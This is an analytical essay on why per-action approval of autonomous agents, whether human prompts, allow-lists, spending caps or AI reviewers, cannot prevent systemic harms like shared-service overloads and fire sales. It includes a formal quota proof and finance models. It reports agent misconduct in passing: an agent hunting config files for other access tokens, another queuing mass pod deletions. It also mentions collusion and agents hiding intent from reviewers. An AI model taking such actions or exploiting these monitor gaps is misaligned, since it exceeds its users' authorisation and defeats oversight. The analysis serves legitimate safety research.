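# Why per-action approval cannot catch systemic harm from many autonomous agents

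## What per-action approval checks and what makes a harm systemic

A software agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as running commands, editing files, sending requests to other computers, and making payments. In 2026, most such agents run on large language models. The usual safeguard is per-action approval, meaning any check that permits or refuses a proposed action based on that action and the agent proposing it. The decision does not depend on what other agents are doing at the same time, so every action can pass the check even when the actions together break something that many people share.

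An outage at GitHub, a service where programmers store and build code, came close to this kind of harm on August 17, 2026. For 7 hours and 47 minutes, logins, automated builds, code reviews and the Copilot coding assistant failed or worked badly. At the worst point, CyberInsider reported, about 20 percent of web and API requests failed, as did about half of some kinds of download. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), the trouble began when traffic reached a new peak and one data center component did not scale with it. Monthly commits, the saved changes that programmers and their agents send in, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. GitHub does not divide that growth between people and agents, but Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* links the surge to coding agents. It adds that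 GitHub set out in October 2025 to expand capacity tenfold and by February 2026 was planning for thirtyfold.

Nothing in GitHub's account of how the August outage began suggests that anyone should have refused a particular request. An agent that finishes a piece of work typically pushes it to a site like GitHub. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic checker for the company's coding agent, lists pushing to the session's own working branch among the actions that the default rules explicitly allow. The rule is sensible because the user wants the push and it uses almost none of GitHub's capacity. But the rule doesn't take into account how many other agents are pushing, so it would still allow the push on a day when there were enough of them to overload the servers. Load was not the only cause of the August outage, since a badly configured scaling rule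 allowed the peak to cause damage and a software bug prolonged it.

### The forms approval takes

In the simplest form of per-action approval, the agent stops and asks a person. Until August 2026, Claude Code did this by default for most subscribers, showing the user each proposed command or file change and waiting for an answer before proceeding. The user can judge the step against their request and what they know of their project, but cannot tell from the prompt whether ten thousand other people are looking at the same one.

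Laboratories have also published figures on how closely people read these prompts. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93 percent of them, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97 percent in August. The high rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands an agent proposes are routine and should be approved. But users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do say no when a question seems worth reading. In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

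The testers had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so a careful engineer on a live system may well do better than 13.6 percent. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but it may also be that people who click fastest are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

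Many users stop answering approval requests. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the figure from the same study at over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions behind them. The lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, of people who rubber-stamp whatever an AI suggests.

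An allow-list approves actions in advance. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, and the agent can use these and edit files inside the project folder without asking. Users can add rules that approve any command matching a pattern. This check does not consider the command's purpose, the contents of the script it starts, or the activity of other agents. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. It put the share that allow any shell command at 5 percent, and the share with rules nearly as broad, such as one permitting every command that starts the Python interpreter, at another 43 percent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI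 had the same Python rule.

For agents that make payments, the check is often a spending limit. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a product in which the agent never holds the keys to the account and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. The company that owns the agent can set a limit per purchase, a budget, a list of approved vendors and an extra approval step for large amounts. Circle offers wallets for agents with caps per transaction, day, week and month. These checks use the amount, sometimes the payee, and, with a daily or monthly cap, what the wallet has already spent. They don't account for spending from other people's wallets. If 10,000 agents each have a limit of $100 per purchase, they can together put $1 million into one small market within a minute without breaking any limit.

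In the newest form, a second AI model decides whether to approve each action. Anthropic's reviewer first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, then examines whatever the filter flags more slowly, with explicit reasoning. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway the reviewer towards approval, or the output of its tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits the reviewer. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer cannot check whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up. On 10,000 real actions, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. They missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

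OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, checks a narrower set of actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and only a step that crosses the boundary goes to review. The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the step's likely impact. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that requests that used to go to a person now go to a model.

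A reviewer could count damage to a shared system as part of an action's "likely impact". Anthropic's default rules also include a group on affecting others, which covers changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent did not create. These reviewers can therefore catch an action that has a large effect of its own beyond the user's machine, but not one with a tiny effect that is harmful only because thousands of agents take it in the same hour. At most, they review a small team of agents working for one user. When one agent delegates work to another, Anthropic's reviewer checks the hand-over and later goes through the helper's full history. A more intelligent reviewer would have the same gap, for a reason that can be stated exactly in a short formal argument.

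### Systemic harm and its neighbours

Systemic harm is damage to a shared system that many actions cause together, but that none of them would cause without the others. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, and 1,200 agents each send one in the same second. The 1,001st request overloads the server, but none of the 1,200 requests would do any damage if it were the only one.

Other definitions are based on the size of the damage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts as systemic any risk of an event that seriously impairs a system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or that may do serious damage to social values, assets or goods. This includes a coordinated virus attack on power stations. For judging approval checks, the cause matters more than the size, because the attack consists of steps that a good checker ought to refuse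 and the overload does not. The paper does support the reasoning behind the narrower definition, which is that good behaviour by each component need not produce a good result for the whole, so the result has to be assessed at the level of the whole.

One agent's error can be enormous without being systemic. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is a small group of programs running together on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic reports that the automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Per-action approval works well against this kind of harm because all of the damage would come from the action under review.

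Misconduct occurs when an agent exceeds what its user authorized. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other access tokens it might use. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness and distinguishes it from misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own, but blocking the action is the defence against both. Approval can therefore catch much misconduct. It is weaker against an agent that hides its intent, because such an agent may write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues caution.

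Deliberate collusion requires a plan that several agents share. For example, two trading agents might agree by message that one will buy to push a price up while the other sells into the rise. A checker that reads outgoing messages could block the one that makes the agreement, but it would probably miss the scheme after that, since each order looks like any other. In systemic harm there is no agreement to find, and the agents may never have communicated. Tacit collusion falls between the two, because pricing programs keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement. Darius and colleagues list it separately from herding among trading agents. Per-action approval has about as little evidence to go on in tacit collusion as in an overload.

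The last problem to distinguish from systemic harm is a fault in shared software that breaks every agent at once. The GitHub outage included one. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's root-cause write-up. Slow replies from one internal service triggered a hidden bug in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, that made it retry failed requests repeatedly. Traffic to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot rose from between 7,000 and 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Per-action approval could not have caught this, because the retries came from the editor, not from any step an agent proposed, and each asked for something the user was entitled to have. The fault differs from systemic harm because correcting the bug would remove about nine tenths of that traffic. GitHub's engineers could not ship a corrected editor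 during the outage, so they blocked the token requests at the entrance and let them back in gradually.

The start of the same outage is harder to classify. According to the write-up that Hochstein quotes, it began because a scaling rule monitored the wrong limits, which sounds like an ordinary fault. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, calls it a capacity failure and says that no code or configuration change caused it. Both accounts can be right, since a rule may be wrong for months and matter only once traffic is high enough. A correct rule would have raised the load at which the system fails, but agents with no knowledge of one another could still have reached that higher load.

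### Externality, liquidity, price impact and leverage

Much of the theory of systemic harm comes from economics and finance, and four of its terms are indispensable.

An externality is a cost of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. Suppose an agent starts an extra round of software tests that is worth $2 to its owner, but the added load slows down 1,000 other users, costing each of them half a cent. The other users lose $5 in total, so the group as a whole is $3 worse off, but the owner still gains $2 and has no reason to stop.

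Liquidity is how easily an owner can sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. Someone with 100 shares of a large company, quoted at $100 each, can probably sell them within seconds for very nearly $10,000. The owner of a $300,000 house who needs the money by Friday might have to accept $250,000.

Price impact is the change in price that a purchase or sale of a given size causes. If a sale of 50,000 shares takes the price from $100 to $99, its impact is 1 percent. The same sale has a larger impact when liquidity is lower. Price impact can also be an externality, because everyone else's shares lose 1 percent of their market value and the seller has no reason to take that loss into account.

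Leverage is the ratio of assets to the owner's capital. A fund that holds $100 million in assets, funded by $10 million of its own capital and $90 million of debt, has a leverage of 10. If its assets lose 1 percent of their value, the fund still owes $90 million, so its capital drops to $9 million, a 10 percent loss. Its leverage is now 99 divided by 9, or 11, even though it has not borrowed any more money.

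## The argument that separate approvals cannot bound a joint effect

A checker with perfect judgement would still let some overloads through if it judged every request separately. The argument for this has four premises.

1. The harm depends on the total. The shared system fails when the combined amount that all agents take exceeds some capacity, C, however they divide it among themselves.
2. No single action reaches the threshold. Any one request, made alone, would leave the system within C.
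3. The checker sees one action at a time. Its decision depends on the request and the agent making it, and never on other agents' requests.
4. Useful actions must go through in normal times. People will not keep a checker that refuses most of their ordinary work.

The checker must let ordinary work through, so it permits a request of ordinary size on a quiet day. It also permits that request on a busy day, because the information it checks is the same. If enough agents make the request in the same hour, the total exceeds C, even though no single request was large enough to refuse on its own.

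The number of agents needed to overload the system depends on its capacity, C, and on the size of an ordinary request. If the system can serve 10,000 units an hour and an ordinary request is for 100, it takes 101 agents. With 100 agents or fewer, the argument fails, and approving every request for up to 100 units is safe.

### The proof

Suppose two agents share a capacity of 10, so their requests are safe together only if they add up to 10 or less. Separate approval sets a limit for each agent and permits any request within that limit, whatever the other requests. Limits of 10 and 10 permit every safe pair of requests, but they also let both agents take 10, for a total of 20. To rule out every unsafe pair, the two limits must add up to 10 or less. Limits of 5 and 5 meet that condition, but they also rule out a request for 8 alongside a request for 1, which would have been safe.

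The same reasoning works for any number of agents. Let q₁, q₂, …, qₙ be the largest amounts that the checker permits each of n agents to take. Because the decisions are separate, all the agents can take their largest permitted amounts in the same hour, for a total of q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ. No permitted combination can exceed this total, so the rule permits an overload exactly when the total exceeds C. A separate rule is therefore safe only if it amounts to a set of fixed quotas that add up to C or less.

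It makes no difference if the checker adjusts an agent's limit to that agent's own circumstances, say by allowing more for an urgent job. If every agent might have an urgent job in the same hour, the limits for urgent jobs have to add up to C or less.

Quotas also rule out a larger share of the safe combinations as the number of agents grows. With two agents, the best rectangle covers half of the safe triangle. With three, the best box covers 22 percent of the safe region, and with ten, less than 0.04 percent. These figures are not estimates of lost work, because real demand doesn't spread evenly over the combinations.

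*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, proves that separate approvals cannot bound the total spending of two agents with a shared budget. If the budget is 10 and nobody has spent anything, each agent may validly spend 6, and together they spend 12. Both agents' checks worked correctly, but neither had access to the other agent's spending. The paper gives two remedies, quotas that add up to the budget and a ledger that checks the total when a payment becomes final. With quotas, one agent cannot use what another leaves unspent.

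### A pool with 1,000 agents

For example, suppose 1,000 agents share a pool of computing capacity that can serve 10,000 units an hour. In a normal hour, 50 of them request 100 units each, for a total of 5,000, which is half the pool's capacity. In an hour of stress, perhaps because another service has failed and every agent is trying to work around it, all 1,000 request 100 units each. The total is then 100,000 units, ten times what the pool can serve.

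| Rule | Normal hour (5,000 units wanted) | Hour of stress (100,000 units wanted) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve any request for up to 100 units | Serves 5,000 | Admits 100,000, and the pool fails |
| Fixed quota of 10 units per agent | Serves 500 | Serves 10,000 |
| Shared counter that stops at 10,000 | Serves 5,000 | Serves 10,000 |

The quota is always safe, but in a normal hour it blocks nine tenths of the work while 9,500 units stand idle. Dividing the units unequally doesn't help unless the operator knows in advance which agents will be busy. The operator might give 100 agents a quota of 100 units each and the other 900 nothing. If the 50 busy agents are a random draw from the 1,000, on average five of them will have a quota, so they can use an average of 500 units, the same as under equal quotas. No other division has a higher average, because each of the 10,000 units has a 1 in 20 chance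 of going to a busy agent.

The shared counter starts each hour at zero, adds the size of each request it approves, and refuses any request that would take the total past 10,000. It serves everyone in a normal hour because some agents can use what others leave unused. In an hour of stress, the first 100 agents get everything they asked for and the other 900 get nothing. The quota would give each agent 10 units, which is fairer, though 10 units may be useless for a job that needs 100. Because the counter favors early requests, agents that see the limit approaching may also race to submit theirs first.

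Every request must wait for the counter's approval, which adds a delay. If the counter breaks, the operator must either stop all work or let everything through. Quotas need no communication at the time of the request. An operator can combine the two methods by giving ten regional counters 1,000 units each and occasionally moving unused units between them. Most requests then need only a nearby counter, but some will fail in one region while another still has unused units.

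Even fixed quotas for each agent limit the total only if the number of agents is also limited. Ten units each is safe for 1,000 agents, but if their owners start another 1,000, the quotas add up to 20,000 units. Since a new software agent takes seconds to start, it is safer to give each owner one quota to divide among all their agents.

An overload may still be unlikely. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents independently requested 100 units in 5 percent of hours. The number of agents making that request in a given hour would average 50 and would nearly always lie between 30 and 70. It would exceed 100 in fewer than one hour in a billion, so approving every request for up to 100 units would be a sound policy. The policy becomes dangerous when something makes many agents request units at once, so the proof's practical importance depends on how correlated the agents' behaviour is.

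### Other proofs about groups of agents

Several other papers from 2026 prove that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together, though most of them concern something other than an excessive total. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) concerns agents' capabilities. Suppose one agent can read a customer database and another can send email to outside addresses. Neither can leak the database alone, but the two together can. Spera's proof needs only two capabilities and a forbidden result that requires both, and Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. Spera also finds that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded agent tasks included a step that needed several capabilities at once, but this figure does not measure how many of the combinations were dangerous.

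Spera suggests listing in advance the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, and checking each group of agents against the list. That could work for a few dozen capabilities, but it is infeasible when the limit is on a total. In the pool, the smallest dangerous combinations are all the groups of 101 agents that each want 100 units, and the number of these groups has 141 digits. A counter covers all of them with a single running sum.

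*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) bases its proof on two sequences of actions by several agents that look identical from one agent's position, though only one of them breaks a company-wide rule, such as a rule that keeps salary data within human resources. A checker with only that agent's information must treat the two sequences alike, so it either misses the violation or blocks harmless work. The same problem arises with the pool, where a request for 100 units looks the same in a normal hour as in an hour of stress.

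The harm can also be a gap between two rates. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which deals with regulated finance, the local check requires that two applicants with the same score get the same decision. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another score above a lender's cut-off. The approval rates then differ by 15 percentage points. If the lender's rule allows a gap of at most 10 points, the lender has broken that rule even though every application passed the check.

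*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also shows that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely in a group. Its main results are about a different problem, that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program. The argument about the pool doesn't depend on those results. The total of 1,000 requests is easy to compute, but a separate checker can't compute it because it sees only one request.

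### Whether each action is really harmless

The premise that no single action reaches the threshold is weaker than the claim that each action is harmless, and critics can attack the stronger claim. If one request pushes the pool past the threshold, perhaps a good enough checker could refuse it. Philosophers have argued about such cases for forty years, and the hardest version is the Harmless Torturers, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

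In a thought experiment by Parfit, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim notices no change from any single turn but is in severe pain by the end. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. A checker that reviewed each press for its noticeable effects would approve all of them.

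Parfit gives two explanations for why the torturers still act wrongly. If pain can grow by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and the total is as large as before. If pain cannot grow this way, each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that inflicts the pain together. Parfit thinks it is better to rely on the second explanation, because more people will accept it. But his principle for it applies only to someone who believes that enough others will act the same way, and a reviewer approving one action at a time has no information about what others will do.

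Parfit also imagines a day when only one torturer turns up, the victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred presses would produce, and the torturer presses the button once. The act and its effect are the same as on an ordinary day, but many people think this torturer does nothing wrong, though Parfit is inclined to disagree. If they are right, whether a press is wrong depends on who else is pressing, and we cannot tell by inspecting the press alone. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that the appeal to a group works at all, and asks why a torturer whose press makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm.

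Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that the case is possible. If a victim were asked after every turn of the switch whether he was in pain, he would say no at the start and yes after a thousand turns. If no two neighbouring settings felt different to him, his answer could never change, so at least one turn must make a difference he can feel. Each torturer therefore risks increasing his pain. Kagan applies the same reasoning to a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders.

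*Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) summarizes Nefsky's reply that Kagan has run into the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap never stops it being a heap, although taking enough of them does. Nefsky thinks everyone has to face this puzzle, so Kagan cannot use it to prove that there is a sharp boundary. One of Nefsky's examples is a meter that shows only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt, the reading could change at any moment, and when it does, the cause is probably a mechanical or environmental disturbance, so it would be a mistake to credit the last tiny increase.

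Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, replies that for any given disturbance there is still a lowest voltage at which the reading would have changed, so some increase made the difference, even if it wasn't the last. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly supports each side. On the best theories of vagueness, every case of this kind has a threshold, but it may be imperceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, crossing the threshold may do no harm that counts.

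Even if Kagan is right and the checker works out the expected harm of each request, approval checks can miss the joint harm. Say an overload costs $100,000 and a request is worth $5 to the agent's owner. A request tips the pool over only if exactly 100 other agents make the same request in that hour. In the example, the number of others is either 49 or 999, so no request is decisive, and a checker that calculates perfectly approves them all. Kagan accepts this kind of result. If a customer knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, Kagan sees no objection to buying the 67th, because it will not change the butcher's order.

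Now suppose that demand is less predictable and each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overloading the pool. The expected harm is $100, twenty times what the request is worth, so the checker refuses it and every other request like it, even when the pool is half empty. In both versions, the checker gives identical requests identical answers, so it cannot admit the first hundred and then stop. In many real systems, each request beyond capacity does a little harm, but a checker can act on that only if it can detect that the system is over capacity.

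In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky suggests that an act can help to bring about an outcome without itself making the difference. If this is right, the checker is in a worse position, because even a complete account of what one request changes might not include any harm. The request could still count as contributing to an overload, but the checker would need to know about the other requests to judge it that way. Kagan's reply therefore doesn't defeat the argument, which needs only the weaker premise that no request would overload the pool on its own.

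### Checkers that remember and checkers that count

The premise that the checker sees one action at a time is the easiest to attack. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) says that every practical enforcement tool its authors know of judges individual actions against a fixed set of rules. That is slightly too broad, because a wallet with a daily cap tracks earlier spending, and Anthropic's reviewer reads a helper agent's full history.

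*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes how a checker with memory could work. The system records, in order, the types of action an agent takes during a session, and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. This would stop an agent from reading a secret file and then messaging an outsider. The guarantee holds only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and doesn't change during the session, and if the system handles requests one at a time. A separate record for each session doesn't help with the pool, because in an hour of stress each of the 1,000 records contains one ordinary request.

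A memory that covers all the agents defeats the argument, but it turns per-action approval into an aggregate limit, a cap on what all the agents together may take. Each request is then judged by whether the new total is acceptable, rather than on its own.

Such a check has to handle requests one at a time. Suppose the counter stands at 9,950 and two requests for 50 units arrive at the same instant. If two copies of the checker both read 9,950, each approves its request because 50 more units would be within the limit, and the total comes to 10,050. The ledger in *Global Coherence* avoids this by checking the total at the moment the spending becomes final.

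Someone must also be able to count the agents' actions. That can be hard when the agents belong to different companies, which may not want to show one another what their agents are doing. Counting is easier for a shared pool, because its owner receives all the requests and can add them up without looking inside any agent. GitHub could count pushes this way. No single company could count a total that builds up across several stock exchanges or cloud providers unless they agreed to share their figures.

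A human who notices a pattern can also defeat the argument, but only by watching the total. Users who answer approval prompts see only their own agents' requests. An engineer who monitors the load on the pool can block further requests, much as GitHub's engineers blocked the token requests in August, but may not have time to act. Requests for 100,000 units would use up the pool's 10,000 units in six minutes if they arrived evenly over an hour, and in one second if they arrived evenly over ten seconds.

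### Caution and "what if everyone did this?"

Very cautious approval can keep the pool safe, but it violates the premise that useful actions must go through. The proof shows that any separate rule that is always safe is a set of quotas, however sophisticated its reasoning, so it serves on average at most 500 of the 5,000 units that agents want in a normal hour. A checker that approves one request in ten at random also serves an average of 500 units in a normal hour, but in an hour of stress it still overloads the pool nearly half the time, because chance often lets through more than 100 requests.

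The operator could instead build a pool ten times as large. Approving every request for up to 100 units would then be safe for 1,000 agents, but the pool would be 95 percent idle in a normal hour. The extra capacity may be worth paying for where it is cheap or where a failure would kill people.

Agents could also restrain themselves by applying the test "what if everyone did this?" before they act. Kagan mentions this test but sets it aside because it doesn't evaluate an act by its own consequences. In the pool example, the result depends on who counts as "everyone". If it means all 1,000 agents, taking 100 units each would overload the pool in any hour, so no agent should ever take more than 10. The agents would then be imposing the quota on themselves, with the same loss of useful work. If "everyone" means only the agents that want units in a given hour, each agent has to know whether there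 are 50 of them or 1,000. An agent might roughly estimate this from public signs, such as slow replies from the pool, but it would then be using information about the total.

Experiments are needed to find out whether language models act on such a question when prompted with it. The test also works only if almost every agent complies. If 1,000 agents take 10 units each, the pool is exactly full, and a single agent that takes 11 overloads it. Restraint by a few agents may achieve nothing, for a reason that Venkatesh calls pre-emption. The standard example is a chemist who turns down a job in weapons research, knowing that another chemist will take it and do the same work. When agents are already waiting for capacity, one that holds back only frees a place for the next in line.

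### Liability after the fact

All four premises still hold if owners have to pay for an overload afterwards. The charge might make hours of stress rarer by changing what the agents ask for, but the checker still can't recognise such an hour.

Suppose the 1,000 owners split the $100,000 cost of each overload equally, at $100 each, and one hour in 1,000 is an hour of stress. Over 1,000 hours, an agent will need 100 units in about 50 normal hours and in the one hour of stress. Each time it needs them, the chance that the pool is about to fail is therefore about 1 in 51, and the expected bill is about $2. The work is worth $5, so the agent requests the units every time, and the pool still overloads in the hour of stress. If each owner's share were $1,000, the expected bill would be about $20, and the agent would never request the 100 units, even in a normal hour. As with the checker that calculates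 expected harm, the right response depends on a total that the agent does not have.

It would also be hard to prove that any one owner caused the damage. Each can truthfully say that the pool would have failed even without their agent's request, since the other 999 had asked for almost ten times its capacity. Splitting the damages equally avoids this problem, but Kagan objects to this kind of accounting because a person's share of a result doesn't show what their own act changed. Liability may be more useful as an incentive, because owners who know they will have to pay $100,000 between them have a good reason to set up a shared counter.

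## Forced sales that each seller is right to make

In the pool example, an outside event made all 1,000 agents request capacity in the same hour. In a financial market, sales can spread without such an event, because one owner's sale can lower the price enough that other owners have to sell too. Economists call these fire sales. *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) defines one as "a forced sale of an asset at a dislocated price".

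The chain usually starts with a shock, such as bad news that lowers the price of a bond. Owners who bought the bond with borrowed money lose part of their own capital, so their leverage rises, and some of them now exceed a limit set by a lender, a regulator or their own rules. They sell bonds and repay debt to get back within the limit. If buyers are scarce, the sales push the price down further. Everyone who still holds the bond loses again, and some owners who had been within their limits now have to sell too.

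### A hundred funds with the same limit

Suppose 100 funds all hold the same bond. Like the fund in the earlier example of leverage, each has assets of 100 and debt of 90, and must bring its leverage back to 10 whenever it rises above that. A price fall of 1 percent cuts each fund's capital from 10 to 9 and raises its leverage to 11. With capital of 9, each fund can hold only 90 in assets, so it sells 9 of its remaining 99 and uses the money to repay debt.

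One such sale moves the price by 0.01 percent, but all 100 together move it by 1 percent. For simplicity, this example assumes that each fund gets the price from just before the sales move it. The 90 that each fund kept is now worth 89.1, its capital is 8.1, and its leverage is 11 again, so it must sell another 8.1. If price impact stays proportional to the amount sold, the third sale is 6.6, the fourth is 4.8, and by the twelfth round the sales are negligible. The price has then fallen by 5 percent in total, and each fund has 5.9 left of its original 10, having lost 1 to the bad news and 3.1 to the forced sales.

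Suppose a risk officer at each fund has to approve every sale. In the first round, the officer sees a leverage of 11, a limit of 10 and a proposed sale that would bring the fund back to exactly 10. The sale's own price impact will cost the fund less than 0.01. Refusing would leave the fund in breach, so the officer approves, as do the officers at the other 99 funds. In the second round, they all see a leverage of 11 again and approve another sale for the same reason.

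Each sale also creates an externality. The first sale of 9 lowers the price, which costs the seller 0.009 and the other 99 funds about 0.9 in total.

This is worse than the overloaded pool in one respect. An operator who could see the total demand on the pool would know when to refuse a request, but a risk officer who knew that the other 99 funds were selling would still approve the sale, because a fund that alone kept its bonds would end the first round with capital of 8.02 instead of 8.1 and leverage above 12. If all 100 funds kept their bonds, each would still have capital of 9, but no officer can decide for the other funds, and their lenders would have to tolerate the breach.

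The limit that triggers the selling is meant to keep each fund safe. *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) similarly describes forced sales by banks as an unintended consequence of rules on capital and leverage.

### Missing buyers and rising margins

A price below an asset's real worth may not attract buyers. Shleifer and Vishny (1992) explain why in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*. The buyers who would pay most for a company's assets are usually other companies in the same industry, which tend to be in trouble at the same time. An airline that has to sell its planes in a recession would get the best price from another airline, but the other airlines are short of money too, so the planes go to someone who has less use for them and pays less. In the example, the natural buyers of the bond are the 100 funds, and all of them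 are selling.

Lenders can make matters worse by raising margins. A margin is the part of a security's price that a trader buying with borrowed money must pay from their own capital. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* reports that the margin on a futures contract (an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date) rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987, the month of a stock market crash. A trader with $150,000 of capital could hold 30 contracts before the increase but only 10 after it, so a trader holding 30 would have had to close 20 even without having lost any money.

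Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe two spirals. In a loss spiral, falling prices cause losses that force traders to sell, as in the 100-fund example. In a margin spiral, traders who are short of money trade less, so liquidity falls and prices swing more widely. Lenders then see more risk and raise margins, which leaves traders even shorter of money. The two spirals reinforce each other, and in the model a small loss can make liquidity drop abruptly.

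Each lender has a good reason to ask for more margin when prices swing. But in the model, margins can also steady the market. If lenders know that a price is low only because buyers are temporarily missing, they can treat it as a cushion against further losses and ask for less margin. The margin spiral starts when lenders can't tell forced selling from bad news. A lender who looks at one borrower and one price often can't tell the difference, because doing so takes information about who else is selling and why.

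### Adding up the losses across banks

Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014), in *Vulnerable Banks*, turned the chain into a formula that a regulator can fill in from banks' published accounts. They assume that after a loss, each bank sells enough to return to its old leverage, that it sells a slice of everything it owns, and that prices fall in proportion to the amount sold. The damage from the first round of sales is then

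AV = (1 / E) × Σₙ (γₙ × aₙ × bₙ × rₙ)

where

γₙ = Σₖ (Hₖ × lₖ × mₙₖ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- AV, the aggregate vulnerability, is the share of all the banks' capital that the forced sales destroy, not counting the direct loss from the shock.
- E is the combined capital of all the banks.
- Σₙ means adding up over every bank n, and Σₖ over every type of asset k.
- aₙ is the value of bank n's assets.
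- bₙ is bank n's debt divided by its capital. This is always one less than leverage as defined earlier, so it is 9 for each of the 100 funds.
- rₙ is the fraction of its assets that bank n loses in the shock.
- γₙ, the bank's connectedness, is the loss to the whole system for each euro of assets that bank n sells.
- Hₖ is the amount of asset k that all the banks hold together.
- lₖ is the fraction by which the price of asset k falls for each euro sold.
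- mₙₖ is the share of bank n's portfolio that is in asset k.

A bank loses aₙ × rₙ in the shock. Multiplying that loss by bₙ gives the amount the bank has to sell, and multiplying again by γₙ gives the loss those sales cause. Each of the 100 funds has to sell 100 × 0.01 × 9 = 9. Each unit sold costs all the holders together about 0.11, so total sales of 900 cost them 100, or 10 percent of their combined capital of 1,000. The step-by-step calculation gave a first-round loss of 9 percent. The formula gives slightly more because it applies the price fall to everything the funds held before the shock.

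Greenwood and colleagues point out that splitting a large bank into many small ones with the same leverage and mix of assets does not change AV. A single fund with assets of 10,000 would have to sell 900 at once, and a risk officer might well ask what the sale would do to the price. A hundred funds that each sell 9 do the same damage, but each sale is too small to prompt that question.

The economists applied the model to 2011 data on 90 European banks, assuming that the government debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half its value. The direct loss was €381 billion, or 40.1 percent of the banks' capital. The forced sales then caused further losses equal to 245 percent of their capital.

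The size of this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Banks in the model can sell everything they own, including mortgages and business loans, and every asset loses 0.1 percent of its price for each €10 billion sold. When Greenwood and colleagues allowed banks to sell only government bonds, the loss from forced sales was 23 percent of capital. They argue that a full correction would push the estimate in both directions, because loans are harder to sell than the model assumes, which would raise it, while banks sell their most liquid assets first, which would lower it. They also found some support for the model in share prices. Among 49 listed banks, shares in those the model rated one standard deviation more exposed to other banks' sales lost about 5 percentage points more between the end of 2009 and July 2011. The sample is small, and the finding supports the model's ranking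 of the banks more than its estimate of the losses.

The 100-fund example is just as sensitive to the assumed price impact.

| Price fall when all 100 funds sell 9 | Total price fall after the 1% shock | Capital left per fund, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.9 |
| 2% | 17.8% | 0.9 |

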